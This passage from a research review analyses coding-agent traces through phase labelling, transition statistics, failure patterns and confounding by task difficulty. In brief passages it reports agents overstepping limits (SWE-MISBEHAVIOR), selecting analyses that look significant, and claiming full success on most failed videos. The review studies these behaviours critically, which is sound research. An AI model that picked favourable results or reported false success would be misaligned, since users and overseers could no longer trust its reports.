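A shorter form keeps only the phases and the number of actions in each. Liu and colleagues give the example of two SWE-agent runs that both resolved the same Django task. The run with the model Devstral Small becomes L5P5LPV: five localisation actions, five patching actions, one more of each, and one validation. The run with DeepSeek-V3 becomes L6P, which is six localisation actions and one patching action, with no validation.

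Liu and colleagues applied the method to 4,000 runs by SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four models. The raw logs averaged 35,664 lines, according to Jyu and colleagues, and the graphs averaged about 35 nodes and 50 edges. Graphs were larger for harder tasks. They were also larger and more repetitive for unresolved tasks, except with Claude Sonnet 4, which explored widely and tested repeatedly even when it succeeded. Resolved runs almost always ended in validation, whereas unresolved runs often ended in localisation or patching. Wasteful steps, such as repeatedly opening the same file, were common in successful runs too.

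In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues built the graph while SWE-agent was working and warned the agent when it repeated itself, skipped a phase or stayed in one phase too long. They tested this on 86 runs with persistent problems. Resolve rates rose by 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and the runs became shorter. The largest rise was from 2 to 6 tasks out of 17. Some of the improvement may come from stricter scoring of the baseline, where a task counted as resolved only if every repeated problem run resolved it.

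### Fixed rules or a language model

An analyst can sort tool calls by writing rules or by giving a language model a list of categories and asking it to label each call. The main advantage of rules is that the same log always produces the same labels, and anyone can trace a wrong label to the rule that caused it. Rules are also fast. Liu and colleagues used them to analyse all 4,000 runs in under four minutes. A language model's labels can change with the model, the prompt or the provider, so Shu and colleagues use them only for a separate set of exploratory measures.

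Language models can classify a wider range of commands than rules can, because they can often identify what an unfamiliar script does, while a rule matches only commands that someone anticipated. Hu and colleagues use both methods.

To compare two sets of labels, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

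Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each labeller uses each label. Suppose two labellers decide whether each of 100 calls is verification. If each marks 50 calls as verification and they agree on 90 of the 100, chance would give 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.8. If each marks only five, with no overlap, they still agree on 90 calls, but chance would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is −0.05.

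Kappa can therefore be very low for a rare category even when raw agreement is high. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of agents overstepping their limits, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human labellers on violations involving file reading, but −0.01 on damage to the environment, which was rare. An analyst studying verification in sessions with few tests should report the raw counts alongside kappa.

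Broad categories are easier to agree on than narrow ones, which is a reason to expect better agreement on three phases than on a long list of detailed purposes. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three recent models labelled the same ten trajectories with the same instructions. All three gave the same action and sub-action to 330 of the 523 passages they had in common, or 63%. They agreed more often on the broad action alone.

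*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) compares rule-based labelling with labelling by language models. The models labelled 54 episodes in which an agent revised its own harness. The researchers then wrote a script to derive two of the labels again, fixing its rules before they looked at the models' labels. The script and the models agreed on the scope of a revision, which depends on counts of files and lines, in at least 51 episodes (kappa about 0.90). They agreed less on whether the agent acted further on a result or handed the work over (kappa 0.64), and the pattern found with the models' labels did not hold with the script's. Sorting tool calls into phases likewise involves both facts, such as whether a call changed a file, and interpretation, such as whether an agent read a test file to diagnose a bug or to check a fix.

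The choice of method can also change a study's conclusion. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) sorts commits by their purpose, such as fixing a defect. Keyword rules agreed with 618 human labels at a kappa of 0.38, while three language models did so at 0.69 to 0.71. Later changes to code by Copilot and Codex differed in purpose from changes to human code when the keyword rules sorted the commits, but not when the models did. Commit messages are free text, so keywords probably do worse there than on shell commands, which follow a strict syntax. The three models also agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the human labels. They may share some errors, so agreement among them is not enough to show that their labels are right.

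Fixed rules can also be consistently wrong. TraceProbe found a passing validation command in only 1.4% to 4.4% of runs, depending on the agent. Yet about 38% of runs contained a recognised validation command near the end, after the last source edit, and most runs resolved their task. Nearly all of these commands may have failed, but it seems more likely that the rule for a "passing" command misses many successful tests. An analyst should read a sample of the runs in which the rule found nothing before concluding that agents rarely test successfully.

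### The ten calls, classified twice

The table below shows two classifications of the constructed session. They differ only in call 9, the `sed -i` command, which counts as a generic command with no phase in one and as an edit in the other.

| Call | Action | Phase if `sed` is a generic command | Phase if `sed` is an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search for `parse_date` | inspection | inspection |
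| 2 | read `src/dates.py` | inspection | inspection |
| 3 | read `tests/test_dates.py` | inspection | inspection |
| 4 | run a script that shows the error | inspection | inspection |
| 5 | edit `src/dates.py` | editing | editing |
| 6 | run `pytest` | verification | verification |
| 7 | edit `src/dates.py` | editing | editing |
| 8 | run `pytest` | verification | verification |
| 9 | run `sed -i` on `src/dates.py` | none | editing |
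| 10 | run `git diff` | inspection | inspection |

Calls 3 and 4 count as inspection because the agent had not yet changed anything. Call 10, `git diff`, is harder to classify. It displays the changes but doesn't run the code, so it gives little evidence that the function now works. The table therefore lists it as inspection, although an analyst could reasonably call it a review of the fix.

A simple measure of how closely an agent tests its work is the share of edits followed at once by a test:

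share = edits whose next call is a test / all edits

If `sed` counts as a generic command, the session has two edits, in calls 5 and 7. A test follows each, so the share of edits followed by a test is 100%. If `sed` counts as an edit, there are three edits, and the call after the third is `git diff`, so the share falls to 2 of 3, or 67%. The last edit or test in the session is then the untested `sed` edit instead of a passing test.

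The second version is correct because `sed -i` rewrites the file. A better rule would check for the `-i` option, since some `sed` commands only print lines. That rule would still miss a Python script that rewrites the same file, but comparing the file before and after each call would catch both edits.

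## How coding agents order their work

Labelling each call turns a trace into a sequence of phases. Researchers describe this sequence with a few simple counts, which show how much an agent read before changing anything, what it did right after an edit, and how it finished.

### Four ways to describe a sequence

The simplest measure is the share of calls that belong to each phase:

phase share = calls in the phase / all calls

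Phase shares ignore order. An agent that ran its tests first and edited afterwards would have the same shares as one that did the opposite. The number of calls before the first edit shows how long the agent looked around before committing to a change:

calls before the first edit = position of the first edit − 1

Reads per edit compares looking with changing over the whole session:

reads per edit = calls that read, list or search files / calls that edit files

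A transition probability shows what tends to come next. For two types of call, *a* and *b*:

P(b | a) = n(a then b) / n(a)

Here n(a then b) is the number of times a call of type *b* immediately follows a call of type *a*, and n(a) is the number of calls of type *a*. The examples below exclude a session's last call from n(a) because no call follows it.

In the constructed session about `parse_date`, with the `sed` command counted as an edit, the phase shares are 50% inspection, 30% editing and 20% verification. The agent made four calls before its first edit. It read or searched files three times and edited three times, so it made 1.0 reads per edit. The transitions between phases were:

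| Phase of the call | Next call is inspection | Next call is editing | Next call is verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection (4 calls with a successor) | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Editing (3 calls) | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Verification (2 calls) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 100% in the bottom row is based on only two calls, so it is weak evidence of the agent's habits. The table would also change if the analyst labeled calls by tool name instead of phase. The `sed` edit would then count as a shell call, and P(shell | edit) would be 100%.

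### Reading and editing in IDE-Bench

*IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports transition probabilities by tool name for 15 models. Each model attempted 80 tasks five times, for a total of 6,000 runs. The tasks include bug fixes, new features and refactoring in eight unpublished repositories, and the harness offers tools similar to those in AI code editors such as Cursor. The models, which range from Llama 4 Scout to GPT-5.2, date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures describe an earlier generation of agents.

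| After a call to | The next call is to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | `edit_file` | 37.0% |
| `read_file` | `read_file` | 32.9% |
| `edit_file` | `read_file` | 55.9% |
| `edit_file` | `run_terminal_cmd` | 8.0% |
| `run_terminal_cmd` | `run_terminal_cmd` | 66.2% |
| `codebase_search` | `codebase_search` | 81.5% |

Agents mostly alternated between reading and editing, while searches and terminal commands came in runs. Mateega and colleagues suggest that agents return to a file after an edit to verify the change. They may, but an agent changing several files also has to read the next file before editing it. Tool names alone don't distinguish the two cases, so an analyst would have to compare the path of the file read with the path of the file just edited.

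The percentages pool all the models' runs, so they are weighted towards models with longer runs and may not describe any single model well. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 65.5 iterations (cycles of the agent loop) per run, and Grok Code Fast 1 averaged 10.9.

Individual models differed a great deal. Reads per edit ranged from 1.70 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 5.29 for Grok Code Fast 1, and the average number of calls before the first edit ranged from 3.12 for Llama 4 Maverick to 11.00 for GPT-5.2. Mateega and colleagues describe Grok Code Fast 1 as the most deliberative model because of its high ratio, but a ratio can also be high because an agent makes few edits. Only 11.7% of that model's iterations contained a successful edit, or about 1.3 iterations per run. GPT-5.2 had a lower ratio, 3.90, but about 6.4 such iterations per run, so it probably read far more in total.

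Mateega and colleagues separately classify iterations by whether they contain a successful edit, only failed edits, or no attempted edit, and call the last group exploration. The median model spent 82.3% of its iterations on exploration. This group includes iterations in which the agent only ran tests, so the figure doesn't measure inspection alone.

The highest figure, 99.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, looks doubtful even on that definition. Successful edits made up 0.9% of its iterations, or about 0.6 per run, yet the model solved 83.75% of the tasks on its first attempt, which it could hardly do without changing the code. It may have made some of its changes through the terminal. The analysis would then count them as exploration, and the transition table would show them as terminal commands rather than edits.

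### Why 8.0% does not mean that edits go untested

The 8.0% is a transition probability, which covers only the next call, so it doesn't measure the share of edits that agents tested. Suppose an agent edits one file, reads another, edits that one too, reads it again and then runs the tests. A read follows each edit, so P(terminal | edit) is zero, although the test run covers both changes.

This kind of delay seems to have been common. Mateega and colleagues recorded 21,173 cases of one terminal command following another. These made up 66.2% of the transitions from a terminal command, so there were about 32,000 such transitions in all. The same calculation gives about 29,500 transitions from an edit, so the agents ran terminal commands slightly more often than they used the edit tool. Roughly 10,800 of the terminal commands began a new run of commands, and only about 2,400 of those came directly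 after an edit. In most cases the agent did something else first, usually reading or searching.

Agents may have run some checks without the terminal. For web applications, the harness also had tools for calling the program's interface and querying its database, which an agent could use to test a change.

The 8.0% can also overstate the share of edits that agents checked, because many terminal commands aren't tests. It is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for that share. To find the share, an analyst needs the text of the commands and has to look for a check anywhere later in the run, not just in the next call.

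### The first and last calls of a turn

A benchmark run starts with a complete task and ends when the agent stops, while an everyday session can contain many turns, each consisting of a user's prompt and the work that follows it. Baumann and colleagues examined how tool use in SWE-chat changed over the course of a turn. Agents tended to begin by reading files, searching for file names and running `git` or GitHub commands. Edits and build commands became more common as the turn went on. When a turn ended normally, the last call was most often a `git` or GitHub command, such as a commit or push, though edits and other shell commands were also common.

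The position figures describe what agents do at each point across all turns. They don't establish that a typical turn runs through the whole sequence from inspection to editing to a commit, because turns vary widely. About 12.6% of the prompts ask for a `git` operation. If a user writes "commit this", the whole turn may consist of `git` commands, which add to the totals for both the start and the end of turns. If a turn has only one call, that call counts as both the first and the last.

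A turn that ends with an edit is also hard to interpret, because the user may then have run the program or asked for tests in the next prompt. The tool categories make testing even harder to identify, because commands such as `python`, `cargo` and `npm` are all in one category, whether they run tests, build a program or start one. That category accounts for 5.9% of the nearly two million calls.

In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last call was to `ExitPlanMode`, the tool an agent uses to leave planning mode once its plan is ready, compared with only 0.1% of all calls. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often interrupt just as the agent moves from planning to carrying out the plan, before it has changed any code.

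In SWE-chat, the ratio of reads to edits also depends heavily on what counts as a read. Dividing the calls for reading files and searching by those for editing and writing gives about 1.4, lower than for any model in IDE-Bench. But agents in SWE-chat also read files with shell commands such as `cat`, `ls` and `find`, which fall into a separate category with commands such as `rm` and `mkdir`. Counting that whole category as reads would raise the ratio to about 2.2. IDE-Bench has separate tools for reading, so a comparison between the two would reflect their harnesses more than how carefully the agents read.

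### Three agents on the same 500 tasks

Differences between agents are easier to interpret when all the agents receive the same tasks. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial agents 500 visual puzzles, such as finding a path through a maze or marking the second largest shape. For each puzzle, the agent received an image and a written instruction, and had 30 minutes to write a program, `solve.py`, that produced a short video of the solution.

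| | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-6-astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Calls before the first write to `solve.py` (median) | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| Calls per task (mean) | 3.2 | 9.2 | 25.3 |
| Time per task (median) | 22 seconds | 105 seconds | 218 seconds |

Luo and colleagues also divided each session into an early, a middle and a late part, and found a different profile for each agent:

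- Codex worked in close to a single pass. It gathered what it needed in a few calls, wrote the complete program and submitted the result, usually without revising it.
- Claude Code worked in stages. It viewed and measured the image early on, wrote the program in the middle and then examined the video it had made. In the late part of the session, 56% of its calls were for viewing images.
- Gemini CLI mixed the stages. It continued to examine pixel values throughout the session while it updated the program, and it wrote or revised code about 3.4 times per task.

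Claude Code checked its own output on 94.0% of the tasks, and Codex did so on 13.8%.

Some of the gap between the medians of 3, 7 and 19 reflects how each agent accessed the picture rather than how thoroughly it prepared. Codex mostly relied on the model's ability to see the picture directly. In one example that Luo and colleagues describe, the image was attached to the prompt, so the model could look at it without making a call. Gemini CLI opened the image file on only 2% of the tasks and instead wrote scripts that read pixel values, averaging 17.1 such operations per task. A trace records inspection only when it takes a tool call, so an agent that finds the relevant material in its prompt will appear to start work without looking.

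The gap also looks smaller when compared with each agent's total calls. By the first write, Claude Code and Gemini CLI had each made about three quarters of their usual number of calls, and Codex had made nearly all of its calls. The comparison is rough because it mixes medians and means, but it suggests that all three agents did most of their tool work before they had a first version of the program. The number of calls before the first edit is easier to compare across agents when it is reported alongside session length.

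Each agent ran with its own model, so these results can't show whether an agent's profile came from the model or the harness. Each agent's mix of tools changed little across the five puzzle categories, with some exceptions. The agents used text recognition on 13.0% of the puzzles that required background knowledge and on none of those that tested perception.

### Tasks that need no edits

That stability was found on puzzles that all required a program, but many requests in ordinary use don't require new code. In SWE-chat, 18.2% of prompts are requests to explain existing code or behaviour, which an agent can do by inspection alone, and 12.1% are requests to create new code.

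Zhuo and Liu (2026), in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, built and studied Ada, an agent that only explores a repository and stops when it judges that it understands the code well enough. Ada has read-only access, so its editing share is zero by design and its reads per edit are undefined. It also has no changed code to test, so verification in the sense used here is absent. Dividing its trace into the usual three phases would put nearly all of it under inspection.

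An analyst needs finer categories to find differences within such runs. Ada has separate tools for navigating the repository and taking notes, and it ends a run by calling `stash_conclusion`, so a trace can show when it stopped searching and began writing down what it had learned. Ada also makes exactly one call per turn and briefly states its reason first, which makes runs easy to align. But this means Ada can't read several files at once, as commercial agents can, so its turn counts aren't comparable with theirs.

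Zhuo and Liu collected 408 runs with several models on six real repositories, under varying instructions. Some runs had no extra restrictions, while others put the agent under pressure to save resources or used a condition called prior suppression, apparently meant to limit its reliance on what the model already knew. In another condition, a coach followed the run and could add a hint to a tool's result or reject the agent's conclusion, which forced it to continue. The order of calls in these coached runs partly reflects the coach's decisions.

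The mix of requests can also change a measure even when the agent's behavior stays the same. Suppose an agent makes four reads and two edits for every bug fix, and eight reads and no edits for every question about the code. Over ten bug fixes, it makes 2 reads per edit. If users also ask it ten questions, the combined figure rises to 6. Phase shares and reads per edit are therefore most useful when analysts calculate them separately for each kind of task.

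Tool-call counts don't explain why an agent made its choices. Zhuo and Liu warn against treating a trace as only a tally of calls, but also against reading a motive into every move. A long period of reading may mean the agent was careful, the agent was lost, or the repository was hard to follow.

### When looking first undermines the result

It makes sense for an agent to inspect code before changing it to fix a bug, but looking at data before choosing what to test can invalidate a statistical result. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) examines what happens when researchers leave this choice to a coding agent.

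A statistical test usually produces a p-value, which indicates how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is 0.05 or lower. If there is no effect and the researcher chose the test in advance, this happens at most 5% of the time:

Pr(p ≤ 0.05) ≤ 0.05

A significance test no longer guarantees its stated false-positive rate when the data influenced the choice of test. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent studying how a minimum wage affects employment. It can analyse teenagers or adults, and after looking at the data it might pick the group with the larger apparent effect. Either test would have been valid if the researcher had specified it beforehand. But if there is no effect in either group and the two tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is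 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. With twenty such tests it is 64%. Revising an analysis after seeing its output is enough to create the problem, even if the agent isn't deliberately searching for a good result.

A session log might show that an agent opened the data in its second call, fitted several models and settled on one in its twentieth. The agent therefore had the opportunity to choose a favourable result, but the log doesn't establish that the results affected its choice, because the agent might have picked the same model whatever the numbers were.

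Gunsilius and colleagues test this by running the agent again. Once it has finished, they reset it and give it the same prompt with random subsamples of the data. They also run the code of its original analysis on each subsample, which shows whether that analysis would have looked favourable there. The selection multiplier, λ, then compares how often the agent picks its original analysis:

λ = selection rate on favourable subsamples / selection rate on all subsamples

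Suppose the agent picks the same analysis on 40 of 100 subsamples, but on 16 of the 20 where the result looks favourable. λ is the ratio of the two selection rates, 80% to 40%, which is 2. It would be 1 if favourable results made no difference. By Bayes' rule, if there is no effect, the chance of a p-value this low given that the agent selected the analysis is about λ times the reported value. A reported p-value of 0.03 would then become about 0.06 and no longer count as significant.

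In simulated data with no real effects, four agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time. The rate for GPT-6.1-Sol was 88%. A correction lowered the rates to near 5%.

The prompt asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", which encourages the agent to look for something that stands out. The rates therefore measure what the agents did in response to that request, not how often they would report a false result if asked to run a particular test. A prompt that fixed the whole analysis in advance would remove this source of selection, but also the freedom to explore that makes an agent useful to many researchers.

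The agents behaved less uniformly on real data. Gunsilius and colleagues gave them the data from Card and Krueger's 1994 economics paper and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. With data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

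Some agents also adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run. This did not solve the problem, because they had chosen the set of tests after seeing the data. The replay method does not rely on the agent's own account of its search, but it requires many additional runs. It also assumes that the agent's way of choosing becomes stable as the amount of data grows, and that the agent accurately reports which analysis it ran.

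## Whether the order of work is linked to success

Task difficulty is a confounder because hard tasks make agents search longer and edit more often, and also make them fail more often. If an analyst pools runs from many tasks, long or untidy sessions will therefore be more common among the failures, even if length and untidiness do no harm.

The first studies of agent traces could do little to establish whether the order of work is linked to success. Bouzenia and Pradel found repetitive loops and errors that set off further errors in 120 traces from three agents, but the sample was far too small to separate the effect of a loop from the effect of a hard task.

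### A pattern that only looks harmful

Suppose agents attempt each of two tasks 100 times, and an analyst marks every run with ten or more reads in a row. The numbers below are invented.

| | Runs with a long search | Resolved | Runs without | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Hard task | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Both tasks | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 78 (78%) |

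Within each task, runs with a long search succeed as often as other runs. Their success rate in the bottom row is 36 percentage points lower only because most of the long searches took place on the hard task.

The simplest way to control for task difficulty is to compare resolved and failed runs of the same task, but this excludes every task that all agents resolve or that none does. The runs also usually come from different agents, which may differ in ability as well as in the order of their work.

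A regression with task fixed effects applies the same idea to many tasks at once:

outcome = task effect + *b* × pattern + error

Each task has its own baseline, which accounts for the task's difficulty, so *b* measures how the outcome differs between runs of the same task with and without the pattern. In the invented example, *b* is zero. Adding an effect for each agent also removes stable differences in ability between agents, provided that each agent's habits vary enough from run to run to allow a comparison.

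Analysts should also set their definitions, such as how many reads count as a long search, before looking at the outcomes. They can then test the same definitions on a second benchmark to see whether the link was specific to the first set of tasks. Task difficulty is still a confounder in this test, because the second benchmark also has easy and hard tasks.

### Run length points both ways

Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção, who discuss this earlier study, had runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks, so they could compare failed and successful runs in two ways.

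The first analysis compared each agent's failed runs with its own resolved runs across all tasks. The failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve, so task difficulty might explain the difference.

They then held the task constant. On 416 tasks some agents succeeded and others failed, and for each of these tasks they calculated:

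difference = mean steps of failed runs − mean steps of resolved runs

The direction reversed in the second comparison, where resolved runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The resolved runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks. This comparison also reflects differences in the agents' abilities, so it doesn't show that taking more steps helps. A weak agent may submit a wrong patch early, while a stronger one keeps reading and testing.

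Limiting the number of steps gives more direct evidence. *CodeTracer* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing failed runs, re-evaluated five models under limits from 5 to 300 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 12.67% of tasks with a limit of 10 steps, 38.00% with 40 and 41.65% with 100, and did not improve further with limits of 150 or more. GPT-5 stopped improving at 40 steps. Agents need enough steps to do the task, but beyond that point a longer run mostly indicates that the agent is stuck.

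### Eight patterns in 2,500 runs

Shu and colleagues tested more specific patterns with their TraceProbe framework. They ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once in each of five settings: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenCode with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. Every agent received only the issue text. The researchers kept runs that timed out or produced no patch.

Eight of their detectors use fixed rules. For each one, an "outcome link" compares how common the pattern is in resolved and failed runs. The published values match an odds ratio:

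outcome link = [*r* / (1 − *r*)] / [*f* / (1 − *f*)]

Search loops appear in 41.1% of resolved runs and 56.1% of failed runs, which gives an odds ratio of 0.55. A ratio below 1 means that the pattern is more common in failed runs.

| Pattern | Rule | Resolved runs | Failed runs | Link on Verified | Link on Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 10 or more searches or reads in a row, with no write or validation command between them | 41.1% | 56.1% | 0.55 | 0.64 |
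| Re-read churn | same file read 3 times within 10 actions, with no write to it | 34.0% | 44.7% | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Tool oscillation | 2 or more read–write–read cycles on a file in which the write failed or the agent later overwrote it | 5.0% | 8.8% | 0.55 | 1.34 |
| Missing late validation | no recognised validation command after the last source edit and within the final 5 actions | 63.2% | 58.2% | 1.23 | 0.85 |
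| Unsupported completion claim | final text contains "fixed", "done" or "resolved", with no successful validation after the last source edit | 7.6% | 9.5% | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Shell instead of tool | a shell command such as `cat` or `grep` where the harness offers a dedicated tool | 15.0% | 14.9% | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| No structured plan | 5 or more writes with no earlier call to a planning tool | 9.1% | 13.3% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
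| Redundant search | same query repeated within 10 actions | 9.6% | 11.4% | 0.83 | 1.19 |

Search loops have the largest gap, at 15 points, but they also become more common as tasks get harder. SWE-bench Verified includes human estimates of how long each fix should take. Search loops occurred in 34.2% of runs on tasks of under 15 minutes and in 67.6% of runs on tasks of over an hour. The failure rate rose from 15% to 60% between the same two groups.

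A rough estimate from the published counts is that if the frequency of search loops depended only on a task's difficulty group (easy, medium or hard), they would still appear in about 50% of failed runs and 43% of resolved ones. Difficulty, measured this coarsely, accounts for 6 points of the 15-point gap. The other 9 could reflect a real link between search loops and failure, differences in difficulty within each group, or differences between the five settings.

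Resolved runs lacked late validation more often than unresolved ones, contrary to the common advice to test before finishing. Difficulty doesn't explain this, because late validation was missing about equally often on easy and hard tasks. The rule for identifying late validation may be partly responsible, since an agent that runs its tests and then takes six more steps to review the diff and delete temporary files counts as lacking it. A confident agent may also make a small, correct fix without testing it, while an agent whose tests keep failing runs them until the end.

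The gap for unsupported completion claims is only 1.9 points, and the rule for detecting these claims is doubtful because it depends on TraceProbe's rule for successful validation, which rarely finds any. For most runs, the detection rule therefore does little more than search the last message for three words.

Shu and colleagues then applied the unchanged rules to all 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, for another 1,330 runs. Search loops, re-read churn and missing plans were still more common in failed runs, but all three links were weaker than on Verified. Missing late validation went from 1.23 on Verified to 0.85 on Pro, changing from more common in successful runs to more common in failed ones. Unsupported completion claims, tool oscillation and redundant searches also changed direction.

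The search loop is the most stable of these signals, but the rates for both benchmarks combine runs from different tasks, and Shu and colleagues do not report a search-loop figure that compares runs of the same task. They also chose several thresholds on Verified before freezing them, so only the Pro results are a test on new tasks.

### Aligning failed runs with successful ones

A second part of TraceProbe compares a failed run with a resolved run of the same task. It finds the longest series of matching actions that occurs in the same order in both runs, with gaps allowed. Two actions match only if their types, targets and effects are compatible. For example, reading `src/dates.py` in one run can match reading it in the other, but a successful edit can't match a failed one.

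TraceProbe groups the unmatched and out-of-order actions into blocks. It rates how well the failed run agrees with the resolved one on file selection (where the agent looked and wrote), edit stability (quick rewrites and repeated failures), and completion behaviour (dead ends and inefficient ordering).

File selection was the most common difference, or tied for it, in all five pairings of settings. With GPT-5.4, the failed run departed from the successful one at file selection in 95.0% of the pairs between Codex and OpenCode. A broader comparison of the same two settings, not limited to failed runs, gives almost the same figure, so the 95.0% does not establish where runs go wrong.

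| Departure from a resolved run | GPT-5.4, failed runs | GPT-5.4, broader comparison | Opus 4.6, failed runs | Opus 4.6, broader comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File selection | 95.0% | 93.0% | 38.5% | 18.6% |
| Edit stability | 37.6% | 31.4% | 15.4% | 13.2% |
| Completion behaviour | 57.4% | 47.0% | 38.5% | 13.6% |

With GPT-5.4, the two harnesses nearly always explore different files, whatever the outcome, so the 95.0% figure is weak evidence about failure. With Opus 4.6, failed runs differ from successful ones in which files they select and how they finish, but there are only 52 such pairs.

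The alignment also works at the level of functions, which separates an agent that never reached the faulty function from one that reached it and made the wrong change. The first such difference typically appeared about 20 steps before the failed run ended, so an analyst could start reading there. The method can't be used to warn a user during the run because it requires a successful run of the same task for comparison.

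In 91.8% to 95.8% of tasks, depending on the setting, agents wrote to a file that the developers' patch also changed, but they resolved only 64.2% to 78.4% of tasks. Many failures therefore happened after the agent had found a relevant file.

### One model in two harnesses

Some patterns come mainly from the harness. With Opus 4.6, the median run had 25.0 tool calls in Claude Code and 16.5 in OpenCode. With GPT-5.4, it had 41.0 in Codex and 22.0 in OpenCode. In both pairs, the harness with more calls also resolved more tasks. Claude Code resolved 77.4% and OpenCode 71.4% with Opus 4.6, while Codex resolved 78.4% and OpenCode 64.2% with GPT-5.4.

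Two pairs are very little evidence that OpenCode's agents should work longer. The harnesses also differ in their tools, instructions and handling of context, any of which could affect both the number of calls and the result.

On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Code and OpenCode had similar resolve rates with Opus 4.6, but the detectors gave very different results. Claude Code made many edits without a structured plan on 49.6% of tasks, compared with 0.4% for OpenCode. OpenCode repeatedly re-read files on 43.6% of tasks, compared with 16.9% for Claude Code. Both patterns were more common in failures when Shu and colleagues pooled all five settings, but neither pattern obviously lowered the resolve rate of the harness that showed it more often. The pooled link may partly reflect which harness produced the run.

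### Agents that read before they edit

Mehtiyev and Assunção argue that the structure of a run predicts success better than its length does. They measured three behaviors for each agent and correlated each one with the agent's resolve rate. The correlation ρ compares two rankings and ranges from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

| Habit | ρ with resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Making the first edit later | +0.68 |
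| Spending more of the first 10 steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on validation | +0.50 |

These correlations are across 19 agents, not across runs, and the agents differ in much more than the order in which they work. Claude Opus 4.5, among the best, made its first edit at step 9.4 on average, while the much older Claude 3 Opus edited immediately and resolved 15.1% of the tasks. A better model may both read first and write better patches, without the reading causing the better patches. Within the SWE-agent harness, changing only the model moved the resolve rate by up to 51.5 points.

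The habits also barely varied within an agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção plotted the habits of six agents against the size of the required patch and found nearly flat lines. The stronger agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation whether the patch was small or large, and the weaker ones spent 12% to 19%. If an agent nearly always works in the same way, its traces can't show how well it would do if it worked differently.

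Trae with the model Doubao resolved 78.5% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on validation, which suggests that heavy testing isn't necessary for a high score. However, this agent may be an unusual case, or the text rules may have missed its tests.

Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could watch for early edits and flag runs that are unlikely to succeed. This might work even if early edits don't cause failure. But the monitor would have to tell an agent's good runs from its bad ones, and the correlations only show differences between good and bad agents.

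### Checking and re-rendering in video editing

*TIMELINE-BENCH* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) controls for both the task and the agent. The benchmark has 56 video-editing tasks, and 15 of its 16 agents edit through code. Each agent attempted each task once, for a total of 896 runs. A run resolves its task if the finished video passes tests of format, content and the client's requirements, plus a quality test in which three models score the video and a professional's reference edit separately. Agents resolved only 14.0% of the tasks. A second outcome is how often an agent's video won or tied when professional editors compared it with the reference edit without knowing which was which.

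Across the code agents, checking their own video correlated with a higher resolve rate (ρ = 0.73). Gupta and colleagues then fitted fixed-effects models to the 810 code-agent runs that delivered a video. They tested 17 features of the agents' work against two outcomes, and used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard for significance, to account for the 34 tests.

One feature was significant in comparisons of runs on the same task. Agents that more often checked a video and then rendered it again did better with the human editors, by 2.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of the feature. When the model also included an effect for each agent, that estimate fell to 1.5 points, and no feature was significant for either outcome.

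The benefit may still be real. The estimate of 1.5 points is most of the original 2.1, and each agent ran each task only once, which gives little data for comparing an agent with itself. There is even less data on resolution, because 35 of the 56 tasks weren't resolved by any agent.

The benefit may also depend on what the agent checks. Only 5.5% of the problems agents reported after a check concerned pacing, story or choice of shots, compared with 66% of the human editors' notes. An agent that looks only for technical defects can check its video repeatedly without finding what the editors dislike.

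The agents did 98% of their viewing and listening to the source material before the first render, which came 72% to 90% of the way through the run. Making a rough cut earlier might help, but the agents did this in too few runs to test it.

Claims of success did not help distinguish good runs from bad ones. Agents claimed full success in 93% of all runs and for 95.5% of the videos that failed a test.

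### Evidence found but not used

A good order of work doesn't help if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from what it reads. *CodeTracer* sorts the steps of solved and unsolved runs into correct changes, useful exploration and ineffective steps. Ineffective steps rose from 22% in solved runs to 40% in unsolved ones, while correct changes fell from 30% to 21%. The paper calls this an evidence-to-action gap, because agents in unsolved runs still find relevant information but often fail to turn it into a correct change.

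The figures only partly support this. If the three shares add up to 100%, useful exploration also fell, from about 48% to 39%. That drop is proportionally smaller than the one for correct changes, but agents in failed runs also seem to have found less.

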